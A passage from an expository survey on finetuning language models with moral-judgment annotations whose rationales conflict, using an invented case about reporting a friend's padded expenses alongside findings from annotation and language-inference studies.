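# Training models on moral judgments when annotators give conflicting reasons

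## What a moral annotation contains and how a model learns from it

A moral annotation records one person's judgment of one case. The case is usually a sentence or a short story about something a person did or is thinking of doing. The annotator says whether the action is acceptable and, in many datasets, explains why in a line or two. Researchers collect thousands of these annotations and train language models on them so that the models answer moral questions roughly as people would.

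People who give the same answer often have different reasons for it. Two annotators can approve of an action for contradictory reasons, and two others can appeal to the same value but reach opposite judgments. Anyone who trains one model on all four annotations has to decide whether and how to account for these conflicts.

### The parts of an annotation

Suppose an annotator writes this about reporting a friend to her employer: "Acceptable, because honesty matters more here than loyalty to a friend." The first word is the *verdict*, the annotator's judgment on the case. Everything from "because" onwards is the *rationale*, the written reason for the verdict. This rationale contains two *considerations*, honesty and loyalty. Each has a *valence*, which is whether it counts for or against the act. Here honesty counts for telling the employer and loyalty counts against it. The words "matters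 more" express *weight*, how much a consideration counts relative to the others in this case.

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) divides moral considerations into values, rights and duties. Values are goods or ideals that people pursue, such as happiness or justice. Duties are obligations to other people or to society that bind us whether or not we feel like acting on them. Rights are claims that a person has against others. Each consideration also has a valence, which is whether it supports an action, opposes it, or could do either depending on context. For example, honesty opposes telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, while the friend's well-being supports it. For driving at the maximum speed of the road, the paper's system listed efficiency as supporting, safety as opposing, and the right to freedom of movement as able to do either.

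Weight is harder to find in the data. Sorensen and colleagues label whether a consideration is relevant to a case and which way it pushes. These labels reveal the conflict in the white lie but don't settle it. In *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, moral philosophers gave each scoring criterion a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). But those weights rate how much a point matters to a good answer, so a model could earn full marks for raising loyalty and then decide against it. In ordinary annotations, annotators express weight through phrases like "comes before" or "matters more", if they express it at all.

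Some researchers replace the free-text rationale with a checklist. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), annotators who judged an everyday action morally wrong ticked one or more of ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and gratitude. A checklist makes rationales easy to count, but it leaves out conditions. An annotator can tick "harm" but can't add that they would give the opposite verdict if there were no harm. Machidon and colleagues also gave the form to language models. They treat the models' answers as "expressed moral grounds", reasons that a reader can inspect and dispute, without assuming that those reasons produced the judgment. The same caution seems right for people, because a written rationale is better evidence of how someone defends a verdict than of how they reached it.

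### Who writes the rationales

Many moral annotations come from crowdworkers, whom researchers pay to do small tasks online. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) showed workers a one-sentence situation and asked for one to five "rules of thumb", each a judgment of an action, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". The workers wrote 292,000 rules for 104,000 situations. For "punching a friend who stole from me", the rules include that it is unacceptable to injure a person and that it is OK to want to take revenge. Both are sensible norms that the situation brings to mind, but no worker gave either as a reason for a verdict on the punch. A reader can therefore see the tension between them but can't tell how any worker would resolve it. *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (2022) is better suited to finding differences between people because three annotators independently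 read the same prompt and reply, and each writes one rule and then labels its moral basis.

Forum comments tie reasons to verdicts much more closely. On r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum, people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters reply with a verdict label and often their reasoning, but only labels in direct replies to the post count towards the forum's final verdict (*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, 2026). For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), Russo, Röttger and colleagues collected 51,776 judgments, each with a free-text rationale, on 1,618 dilemmas from these threads, an average of 32 per dilemma. To get a two-way verdict, they dropped comments that blamed everyone or no one and those that asked for more information, so the dataset excludes some ways of judging a case.

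The comments also vary in confidence, which verdict labels don't capture, so counting verdicts gives certain and uncertain comments equal weight. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* describes one thread in which 39% of the comments on the majority side were certain, compared with 90% on the minority side.

Annotations come from experts less often. For *MoReBench*, 53 moral philosophy experts wrote over 23,000 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, with at least 20 for each. The criteria are closer to a marking scheme than to a person's rationale, because they set out what any good reasoning about the case should include or avoid rather than defend the expert's own verdict. A second expert could then add to the list or edit it.

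The reasons in a moral annotation can also come from other language models. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021) reviewed the datasets of explanations then available and found that human annotation accounted for more than 90% of them. *Post-training* (2025), a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing, describes the use of language models at each stage of building training data as increasingly common. ValuePrism, a dataset by Sorensen and colleagues, is an early moral example in which the situations came from people but GPT-4 wrote the considerations and explanations. Reasons written by a model can conflict, but the conflict doesn't record an actual disagreement between people.

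### What finetuning does with a target

Finetuning takes a model that has already learned to predict text by training on a very large general corpus, and trains it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Each example pairs an input, here the moral case, with a *target*, the text that the model should produce in response. The model goes through the target one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the target.

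In symbols, for a case $x$ and a target $y$ with tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, training lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Take a target that is the single token "acceptable". If the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.9 the loss falls to about 0.11. Jurafsky and Martin stress that this is the same guess-the-next-token objective as in the original training, with different data. In many setups the loss covers only the target. RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter on the practical side of the method, explains that developers mask out the prompt, so the model learns to write the response and not to predict the question.

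All the moral content therefore has to come from the target text. The loss has no term for whether a reason is sound or consistent with the reasons in other examples. If two annotators contradict each other, training raises the probability of both texts. But the probabilities of all possible responses to a case sum to one, so the annotators' texts compete for probability. Jurafsky and Martin describe supervised finetuning as training on questions paired with correct answers, or instructions paired with responses. That works well when a question has one correct answer, such as the capital of France. When a single case has ten conflicting annotations, somebody first has to decide what the target should be.

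### Three kinds of target

Researchers usually build the target in one of three ways. The examples below all use the same annotator, who approves of reporting a friend's inflated expense claims.

| Target | Example of the text the model learns to produce | Probability that training raises |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | "Acceptable." | p(verdict, given the case) |
| Reason, then verdict | "The money comes out of her colleagues' bonuses. Acceptable." | p(reason, given the case) × p(verdict, given the case and the reason) |
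| Verdict, then reason | "Acceptable. The money comes out of her colleagues' bonuses." | p(verdict, given the case) × p(reason, given the case and the verdict) |

Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives these factorisations for explanations in general and calls the two orders explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain. The two products are mathematically equal, since both give the joint probability of the verdict and reason. But the order matters when the model generates text, because a reason written first can influence the verdict, while one written afterwards can only justify it.

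Training a model to give its reason before its verdict doesn't guarantee that the reason determines the verdict. Sun warns that even step-by-step reasoning that precedes an answer may rationalise it after the fact. The training text can have the same defect. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026), which deals with questions about images rather than moral cases, built each rationale from the known correct answer and then trained on both orders with the wording unchanged. Half of the targets therefore put the reason first even though it was derived from the answer. Moral datasets raise a similar doubt. A forum comment contains a verdict and a reason, but their order on the page doesn't show which came to the commenter first, and the researcher chooses their order in the training target.

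Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, trained models on the verdict alone and on a rule of thumb followed by the verdict. In one example, the situation is reminding a coworker who crashed into your car to pay for the repair. The rule is "If you crash into someone's car, you should pay for their repairs", the moral basis is fairness, and the verdict is "You should". The record is this simple partly because Liu and colleagues kept only situations with a single underlying moral basis, although they acknowledge that a situation can have several. Verdict-first formats are also common at test time. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) used one prompt that allows only "It's good", "It's wrong" or "It's acceptable", and another that requires a label followed by a paragraph of explanation.

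### A case with ten annotators

In an invented case, ten annotators judge the action "telling the employer that a friend pads her expense claims". They fall into four groups.

| Group | Annotators | Verdict | Rationale | Main consideration and its valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Acceptable | Honesty requires disclosure, whoever gains or loses. | Honesty, supports |
| B | 3 | Acceptable | The money comes out of colleagues' bonuses. It would be wrong to report her if nobody were hurt. | Harm to colleagues, supports |
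| C | 2 | Unacceptable | Honesty required speaking to the friend first. | Honesty, opposes |
| D | 2 | Unacceptable | Loyalty to a friend comes before the firm's money. | Loyalty, opposes |

Groups A and B reach the same verdict for incompatible reasons. Group A considers gains and losses irrelevant, while Group B judges the case entirely by them. If the padding came out of a travel budget that would otherwise go unspent, so that nobody lost anything, Group A would still approve of telling the employer, but Group B would not. If Groups C and D kept their verdicts, a six-to-four vote in favour would become seven to three against.

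Groups A and C show the opposite pattern, a shared value and opposed verdicts. Both appeal to honesty. Group A takes it to mean that the employer should know, while Group C takes it to mean that the friend should have heard about it first, to her face. Someone who tagged each rationale with its main value and nothing else would file the two groups together. (C and D, who agree with each other, may not agree for long: a frank talk with the friend beforehand might satisfy Group C, and would do nothing for Group D.)

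The training target determines which parts of this table a model can learn. Using only the majority verdict teaches the model "acceptable" and discards the four dissenting verdicts and all the reasons. Using all ten verdicts as separate examples preserves the six-to-four split, but Groups A and B become six identical examples, so the model can't learn from this case that three of those people would change their verdict if nobody were hurt. Adding the rationales restores that condition, because Group B wrote it down. The model then has one input with four conflicting continuations, and it can't determine whose reasoning to continue unless the input also identifies the annotator.

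## The same verdict for incompatible reasons

Six of the ten annotators in the expense case approve of telling the employer, but three of those six would disapprove if nobody were hurt. Many differences between reasons are harmless, so researchers need a way to identify the differences that would lead to different verdicts on other cases.

### Complementary, different and incompatible rationales

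Two rationales for one verdict are *complementary* when each annotator would accept the other's reason as further support for it. One annotator might approve of telling the employer because the firm has a right to know where its money goes, and another because the friend will get into worse trouble the longer she carries on. Both could accept both reasons, so if one no longer held, they could keep their verdict because of the other.

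Two rationales are *merely different* when they appeal to different considerations but don't show what verdict each writer would give if their own consideration were absent. For example, one annotator writes "honesty matters" and another writes "her colleagues lose money." The first annotator may or may not also care about the colleagues. Most one-line rationales are probably of this kind, because someone explaining why an act is acceptable has little reason to add when it would stop being acceptable.

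Two rationales are *incompatible* if they contradict each other or imply different verdicts on some variation of the case. The rationales from groups A and B do both, but only because each group added a few words about whether it matters who gets hurt. Without those words, the rationales would be different but compatible.

We can test whether two rationales are incompatible by changing only one fact in the case and working out what each rationale then implies. Let $v_i(x)$ be the verdict that rationale $i$ implies on version $x$ of the case, with "undetermined" as a possible value. Two rationales that agree on the original case are incompatible if, for some version $x$, both verdicts are determined and $v_i(x) \neq v_j(x)$. The table shows the expense case with two changes, made separately and then together.

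| Version of the case | A (3) | B (3) | C (2) | D (2) | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | 6 to 4 |
| The money comes from an unspent travel budget, so nobody is hurt | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | 3 to 7 |
| Colleagues lose out, but the friend has already had a frank talk and a warning | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable | 8 to 2 |
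| Both changes | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable | 5 to 5 |

The last two rows assume that Group C wanted nothing more than the frank talk, but their rationale implies only that honesty would no longer count against telling. The vote was different in each of the four similar cases even though the voters' principles stayed the same, and nobody could have predicted the last three votes from the verdicts in the first row.

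One weakness of the test is that almost any two reasons will lead to different verdicts if the variation is strange enough. Honesty and concern for colleagues might do so if the employer shot dishonest staff, but a model is unlikely to need a verdict on that. The useful variations resemble cases the trained model will be asked about. For example, who pays for padded expenses does vary from firm to firm.

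The test can also reveal that two annotators' reasons are incompatible when their verdicts diverge, but matching verdicts don't show that the reasons are compatible, because one annotator may have swapped one reason for another. Working out what a rationale implies also involves guessing about its writer. Showing the writer the changed case and collecting a new verdict would be better evidence, though it requires a second annotation.

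### Agreement without shared reasons

Judges on a panel must decide who wins a case, but they often disagree about why that side should win. The legal scholar Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls the usual solution an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which the judges agree on the result and a narrow explanation for it but leave the deeper theory unsettled.

The variation test is easy to apply to his examples. People who want the law to protect endangered species may believe that they owe something to nature itself, that the species keep ecosystems stable, or that an obscure species might yield a medicine. They would disagree about a beetle with no ecological role or medical promise, since only those who feel an obligation to nature would still have a reason to save it.

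Sunstein also lists reasons judges might keep Roe v. Wade, the 1973 abortion decision that the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Some respect precedent, some care about women's equality or privacy, and some think that abortion restrictions don't protect fetuses in practice. Evidence that a restriction did protect fetuses would give only the last group a reason to reconsider.

Sunstein thinks judges are often right to leave theory out of their rulings. They have many cases and little time, and leaving it out lets them avoid attacking each other's deepest convictions when the case doesn't require it. The losing side can also accept a narrow ruling more easily, because its own theory may still prevail in other cases. The US Sentencing Commission worked this way. Its seven members disagreed about how to rank crimes by severity and had no evidence linking small differences in punishment to crime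 prevention, so they based their guidelines mainly on average past sentences. However, Sunstein warns that the commission may have built ignorance, confusion or prejudice into its rules.

An agreement like this can settle one case because the parties only need to agree on the result. The next case is harder because somebody has to decide whether it resembles the last one in the respects that mattered. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) accepts that low-level reasoning can give an inadequate account of which similarities are relevant, and that this may push judges towards broader theories. He adds that people who disagree on an abstraction move to something more particular. A language model has to go the other way, from particular verdicts to cases that no annotator saw. When a new case exposes a disagreement between judges, they can argue it out, but a model trained on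 verdicts alone has no comparable argument to draw on.

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the political philosopher Rawls (1987) discusses how people with opposed religions and philosophies can agree on general principles of justice. He compares such principles to theorems that follow from several sets of premises. A believer may support toleration because her faith leads to it, and a follower of Kant or Mill may support it as part of a whole philosophy of freedom.

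Rawls distinguishes a real consensus from a truce by asking whether each side would still support the principle if its own view became dominant. His believer and his liberal would. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would have accepted toleration only while neither side could win, because both held that rulers had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy.

This is effectively a variation test, and it shows that contradictory reasons don't always lead to different verdicts. A religious and a secular defence of toleration can contradict each other and still support the same verdict in every case likely to come up. Training a model only on those verdicts would lose little, but a model trained to write rationales would still have to deal with the contradiction.

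### How far agreement on verdicts extends to reasons

Machidon and colleagues had annotators tick principles on a checklist and measured how much of the agreement on verdicts carried over to the reasons. They took 500 short English cases from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgment problems, with 100 from each of its five parts: commonsense morality, deontology (whether an excuse releases someone from a duty), justice, utilitarianism and virtue. Many ETHICS items depend on factual plausibility or surface wording, so the researchers kept only those that seemed to need a moral judgment.

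Three people from a pool of five judged each case. Annotators used the checklist only for the commonsense and deontology items. For the deontology items, they first said whether the excuse was impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong, and could then add principles if they saw the case as a moral one.

To compare the ticks, Machidon and colleagues used Jaccard overlap, the number of principles that two people both chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose:

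$$J(P,Q) = \frac{|P \cap Q|}{|P \cup Q|}$$

If one annotator ticks harm and truthfulness and another ticks harm and respect, they share one of the three principles they ticked between them, so their overlap is 0.33. The frontier models in the study were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2.

| Comparison | Agreement on verdicts, all five parts | Overlap of principles, commonsense | Overlap of principles, deontology |
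|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with each other | 0.881 | 0.420 | 0.265 |
| Frontier models with each other | 0.912 | 0.687 | 0.478 |
| Models with annotators | 0.883 to 0.889 (each frontier model against the majority label) | 0.350 (pooled over models) | 0.235 (pooled over models) |

The annotators usually agreed on the verdict, but on average shared well under half of the principles they ticked. The frontier models matched the majority label about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, and the models' reasons were more like each other's than like people's.

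Part of the gap comes from the measure. Two people who both consider an act harmful get an overlap of only 0.5 if one also ticks disrespect, even though their reasons are probably complementary. Annotators agreed more often when they had to pick a single option, at a rate of 0.632 on the status of an excuse and 0.727 on the reason for a justice verdict. Both rates are still below 0.881, but the comparison is rough because 0.881 is an average over all five parts.

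In one deontology item, a driver claims he doesn't have to pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. All three annotators and every model rejected the excuse. Two annotators marked it as irrelevant, presumably because drivers owe the toll no matter who owns the car. But every model marked it as morally wrong, which Machidon and colleagues interpret as a reaction to the theft.

Suppose the driver had borrowed the car with permission. The excuse is as irrelevant as before, so the two annotators should still reject it, but anyone who rejected it because theft is wrong can no longer give that reason. The models would probably reject the new excuse too, since they could easily find another reason to do so. The checklist can't confirm this, because Machidon and colleagues never varied the cases. They measured how much the stated reasons differ, and their figures combine complementary,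 merely different and incompatible reasons in unknown proportions.

The toll booth is typical of the deontology items. Annotators most often called an excuse irrelevant (37.9% of their choices), while the frontier models most often called it morally wrong (57.0%). Annotators ticked promise-keeping more than any other principle in this part (26.9% of their ticks), and the models ticked it far less. On commonsense items, both ticked harm most often, but the frontier models ticked respect more often than annotators did, and promises and truthfulness less often. It is doubtful that those ticks reflect what drives the models' verdicts, but if they do, the models would be most likely to go wrong where somebody breaks a promise and nobody suffers.

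A high score on verdicts also didn't guarantee a human-like mix of reasons. Claude and Gemini matched the majority verdict almost equally often, but Gemini's mix of reasons was considerably further from the annotators'. There were only five annotators, all from a broadly Central European background, so the human figures could easily change with different people.

### Evidence from language inference

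Researchers on language inference have looked more closely at the reasons behind shared answers, though not for moral questions. In their task, an annotator reads a premise and a hypothesis, then says whether the hypothesis is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). The results can show that people agree for different reasons even on questions about plain meaning, but not how often this happens with moral judgments.

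Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, collected at least ten explanations for each of 122 items in a dataset called LiveNLI. For 16 items, about 13%, annotators chose the same label but explained it very differently, which they call within-label variation. Explanations counted as different if they focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions.

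In one LiveNLI item, a speaker is sick of winter because everything looks so dead, and the hypothesis is that the speaker is sick of summer. One annotator called the hypothesis false because the speaker had named winter, not summer. Another called it false because somebody who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. These rationales look incompatible. If the hypothesis were that the speaker is sick of late autumn, when the leaves are also dead, the first annotator would presumably still answer "false", and the second would probably answer "true".

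A different method can give a much higher share. For *LITEX* (2025), a trained annotator sorted explanations of 1,002 items into eight kinds of reasoning. Six kinds rely on the text, such as reasoning about word meaning or about something the premise never mentions, and two rely on world knowledge. Each item had three explanations for the same label, and on 613 items (61%) the three explanations fell into more than one category.

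That figure isn't comparable with Jiang and colleagues' 13%. The items came from another dataset, the annotator split some long explanations into several parts, and a change of category is a less strict criterion than a very different explanation. The people who wrote the explanations were also justifying a label they had been given rather than one they had chosen.

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, applied the same eight categories to explanations from four annotators in LiveNLI and four in a second dataset, VariErr, in which annotators chose their own labels. Even on items where all four gave the same label, only 62% of the pairs of explanations in LiveNLI and 76% in VariErr shared a category. After correcting for chance, they also found that annotators who reasoned in the same way usually gave the same label, and that a shared reason predicted a shared label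 better than the reverse.

Some of this asymmetry may come from the categories themselves. There are eight categories and only three labels, and some categories are closely tied to one label. For example, an explanation that the premise never mentions something nearly always goes with "neutral". A shared value may predict moral verdicts less well than a shared kind of reasoning predicts labels in language inference, since Groups A and C both appeal to honesty but reach opposite verdicts.

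The same person can also keep an answer and change the reason. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had annotators judge a hypothesis against a written caption, then against the photograph the caption described. The researchers compared 850 pairs of explanations, each pair from one person, drawn from the 170 items on which the pattern of disagreement had shifted.

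| Label | Reason | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | 414 |
| Same | Same | 234 |
| Same | Changed | 157 |

The remaining 45 pairs were mostly unclear or followed rarer patterns. Excluding those, annotators who kept their label changed their reason in 157 of 391 pairs, or about 40%. The sample overstates how common this is because it leaves out items where the pattern of disagreement did not change. But the result confirms the weakness in the variation test, which is that an annotator who gives the same verdict after the case changes may be giving it for a different reason.

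### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

The annotators' written reasons, however, may not be what led them to their verdicts. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that people usually reach moral verdicts by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards. His best-known evidence comes from a story about adult siblings, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once, in secret and with contraception. Many people condemned the act, gave reasons that the story had already ruled out, and stuck to their verdict when an interviewer pointed this out. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. If annotators work in the same way, Group B's remark about bonuses may not predict what they would say about the unspent travel budget.

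Royzman, Kim and Leeman disputed this interpretation in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). They argued that most participants didn't believe the siblings' act was harmless. Someone who still expects harm can keep citing it without being confused or making anything up.

Their criticism applies to the variation test. If a Group B annotator keeps the verdict "acceptable" when nobody is hurt, the stated reason may have been false, or the annotator may doubt that expenses can be padded without costing anyone money. A researcher who runs the variation should therefore also ask whether the annotator believes that nobody is hurt.

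A verdict can have a basis even when the person who gives it can't explain it. Sunstein points out that a person can know that slavery is wrong without knowing exactly why. The verdict is then more secure than the rationale, which makes it harder to use the rationale to predict the next verdict.

Asking the people who chose the labels to explain them helps a little. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023), an earlier version of the LiveNLI paper, calls such explanations *ecologically valid*. Annotators who explain their own labels may still be rationalising, but they don't have to guess at someone else's reasons. Riedler and colleagues' annotators also changed many of their reasons when the evidence changed, so they weren't just repeating stock phrases. This doesn't show whether the reason or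 the verdict came first, because someone who was rationalising would also adapt their reasons to the evidence.

A rationale can still be useful if the annotator came up with it after the verdict. When it contains a condition, as Group B's does, a researcher can use it to predict verdicts on new cases and check them. If all three members of the group judge the travel-budget version "unacceptable", the prediction was correct. If they accept that nobody is hurt and still approve, the condition doesn't describe how they judge, and a model that learned it from their text would get their next verdict wrong as well.

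## Opposite verdicts from shared values

Groups A and C both appeal to honesty, but Group A approves of telling the employer and Group C doesn't. People who share a value can reach opposite verdicts for at least four reasons. They may weigh it differently against other values, disagree about whether it counts for or against the act, disagree about whom it protects, or assume different facts about the case.

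### Four sources of divergence

Suppose a dying man asks his nurse whether his estranged son has called, and the son hasn't. Two annotators both value honesty and want to spare the man pain, and they differ only in how much weight they give each. One puts honesty first and thinks the nurse should tell the truth, while the other puts comfort first and approves of a lie. *Spanning our differences*, a paper on physicians' moral beliefs, reports Haidt's finding that moral disagreement often takes this form. In his account, people share a few basic concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty, and argue over how much each one counts.

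Groups A and C disagree about valence, since Group A thinks honesty is a reason to tell the employer and Group C thinks it is a reason not to. Persuading everyone to care more about honesty wouldn't make the groups agree, and would probably make both surer of their verdicts.

People can also disagree about whom a value protects. Suppose a pensioner wastes a telephone scammer's afternoon by pretending to look for her bank card. One annotator disapproves, thinking that we owe honesty to everyone. Another approves, thinking that we don't owe it to thieves.

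Political disagreements about harm may work similarly. In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues report twelve studies in which liberals and conservatives disagreed about who is especially vulnerable to harm. These assumptions predicted moral judgments, and usually explained the link between ideology and judgment better than Haidt's moral foundations did. Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers, told Buffalo Insights that the two sides' underlying values "aren't that different to begin with". Their views of who is vulnerable also overlap. In PsyPost's *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, Womick says that even people at the political extremes rank the groups in much the same order, with immigrants more vulnerable than police officers.

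People may also disagree about what violates purity. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* describes the view that everyone understands defilement, but that conservatives might see it in sexual acts and liberals in pollution.

Finally, two annotators can agree about all of this and still imagine different events. The expense case leaves open whether the employer already knows. In some firms, managers let staff round up their claims as an informal perk. An annotator who imagines such a firm may think the friend isn't deceiving anyone, so honesty gives no reason to report her.

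These sources overlap. Group C seems to assume that nobody has spoken to the friend, which isn't stated in the case, so its view of whether honesty counts for or against the action depends partly on a factual assumption. Beliefs about vulnerability also mix facts with values. Someone who cares little about harm to police officers may believe that officers rarely come to harm, or may think that harm to them matters less.

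### What the tag "honesty" hides

The table gives a pair of rationales for each source of divergence. A researcher who recorded only the main value in each rationale would label all eight "honesty".

| Source | Approves | Disapproves | What the rationales must state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight: lying to the dying man | Honesty matters, but his comfort matters more. | His comfort matters, but honesty matters more. | The competing consideration, and which one wins |
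| Valence: reporting the friend | Honesty requires telling the employer. | Honesty required speaking to the friend first. | What the value asks people to do in this case |
| Whom it protects: misleading the scammer | Nobody owes a thief honesty. | We owe everyone honesty. | Who can claim the value's protection |
| Facts: reporting the friend | Her employer believes the claims, and honesty means correcting that. | Her employer knows and doesn't mind, so she isn't deceiving anyone. | The assumed fact, and the verdict if it were false |

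Valence labels like those in ValuePrism would separate Groups A and C. But the two annotators who disagree about the dying man would still get the same label, because both think honesty counts against the lie.

Full sentences are better than tags but can still be ambiguous. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* sorted people's explanations of their verdicts into types, including moral conviction and reasoning about the context. Agreement on these two types was only moderate, with F1 scores of 0.59 and 0.62. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed cases and false alarms.) The paper suggests that it was hard to tell whether a statement expressed a personal principle or a reading of the situation. Separating factual disagreements from disagreements about values requires the same distinction. It would probably help to ask annotators directly what they assumed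 and what would change their minds.

### Facts that the case leaves out

Short cases leave annotators to fill in much of the situation. In an example from *BASIL* (2025), a study of sycophancy in language models, Anna skips her friend's wedding because it is too far away. Her decision looks better if we learn that she supports three children and can't take any more days off work.

In *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2023) supplied the missing context with photographs. Their dataset, NormLens, pairs about 2,200 images with actions. Five people judged each pair as morally wrong, morally okay or physically impossible, and explained why.

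| Judgments given for a pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| All the same | 934 |
| Wrong and okay | 322 |
| Wrong and impossible | 351 |
| Okay and impossible | 376 |
| All three | 230 |

Annotators gave different answers on more than half of the pairs, and on about 10% they used every option. These figures include the answer "impossible", which isn't a moral verdict. In 552 pairs, or about a quarter, at least one annotator called the action wrong and another called it okay. The true share may be higher, because the researchers kept an explanation only if a second worker agreed with it.

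Han and colleagues attribute the splits to cultural differences and diverse perspectives, but they didn't test this. Everyone judging an action saw the same photograph, which removes some factual disagreement, though a photograph leaves things out. In response to a photograph of a concert, one annotator found reading a book there rude, while others found it acceptable or impractical. The first annotator may have assumed that the musicians were already playing.

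In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) generated the missing facts instead. They asked GPT-3 for contexts that would make an everyday action more or less acceptable, each with a reason. They removed poor answers with a classifier trained on human ratings, then trained a smaller model on the rest. That model wrote new contexts, which they filtered and used for further training. The final dataset has 578,000 contexts for 115,000 actions. For example, setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable in a field of dry grass, because the fire is likely to burn out of control. Human raters accepted about 86% of a sample of contexts and 98.5% of the rationales.

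Unlike a tag, each of these rationales gives a fact, the direction in which it shifts the judgment, and the reason. But the method works best when everyone agrees on the direction. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that groups of people disagree about whether some contexts make an action more or less acceptable, and they settled such differences in their ratings by vote. When they asked their model for a context that would make offering people money less acceptable, it generated one in which the recipient was financially vulnerable. They counted this as an error because they judged that it made the offer more acceptable, but a reader thinking of exploitation rather than charity might find the offer less acceptable.

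Both datasets date from 2023, and neither systematically recorded which facts the annotators assumed. Newer work takes several approaches, including predicting where people will disagree. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) studied arguments that annotators had tagged with the values behind them. One argument is that a multi-party system would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator might read this as an appeal to equal opportunity, and another as an appeal to achievement and personal security.

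Homayounirad and colleagues tested how well models could predict disagreement among four annotators who tagged eight values. Their best model, trained directly to flag disagreement, reached an average F1 of 0.80, against 0.51 for random guessing. Models that predicted each annotator's tags and then compared them scored only 0.25 to 0.36. Researchers could use a model like the best one to decide where to collect more annotations, but not to learn why people disagreed. It also predicts disagreement about values rather than verdicts. The team warns that some apparent disagreement may be noise.

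Their results raise another problem, which is that two people may tag the same rationale differently. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) found the same problem when annotators assigned values to the morals of stories. The annotators tended to agree on explicit appeals to cooperation or sacrifice but disagree on more abstract morals, such as those about seeking the truth.

In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 variants of each of six actions, including euthanasia, stealing and killing to protect someone, and had 101 people respond with blame, support or neither. Their system grouped the variants of each action by how people's verdicts were split, then learned which facts went with each group. It predicted the most common verdict about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models prompted directly.

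In one variant, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. About 59% of the judges supported the farmer, 18% blamed him and the rest were neutral. The sentence doesn't mention a weapon, but the system's list of contextual features includes "Armed attacker". If the farmer's supporters also assumed the stranger was armed, they and his critics were judging different situations. We can't tell from the verdicts whether they did, and grouping cases by the spread of verdicts can combine cases that divided people for different reasons.

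In *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026), three people rated each of 21,977 actions, shown with an image, from 1 to 5 for acceptability and said whether they had relied on the text, the image or both. For about 82% of the actions, the majority label was the image or both. For example, accepting an opened bottle of water from an older stranger sounds risky, but annotators rated it neutral because the image showed an overheated person and a concerned adult in a public place in daylight.

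With the image fixed, agreement on the ratings was fairly high, at 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Park and colleagues didn't collect ratings without images, so this doesn't show that the images removed disagreement. They also asked annotators to reconfirm any rating that differed from a model's prediction by at least one point, which may have increased agreement. And an annotator who ticks "image" doesn't specify which fact in the image mattered.

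### Factual and fundamental disagreement

Spelling out the consequences of a dilemma doesn't always produce agreement. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators read 100 everyday dilemmas with the consequences included. They agreed almost perfectly on what was best for the person described (0.92 on a chance-corrected scale), but much less on which action was preferable (0.32 to 0.36). They may have given that person's interests different weight, or assumed different facts about things the text didn't cover.

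Philosophers have long argued about how much moral disagreement would survive if people agreed on the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of people who disagree about the death penalty because they have different beliefs about its effects. The entry calls a disagreement *radical* if it would persist in the best circumstances human inquirers could hope for. *An Alternative to Relativism* uses *deep* for much the same idea.

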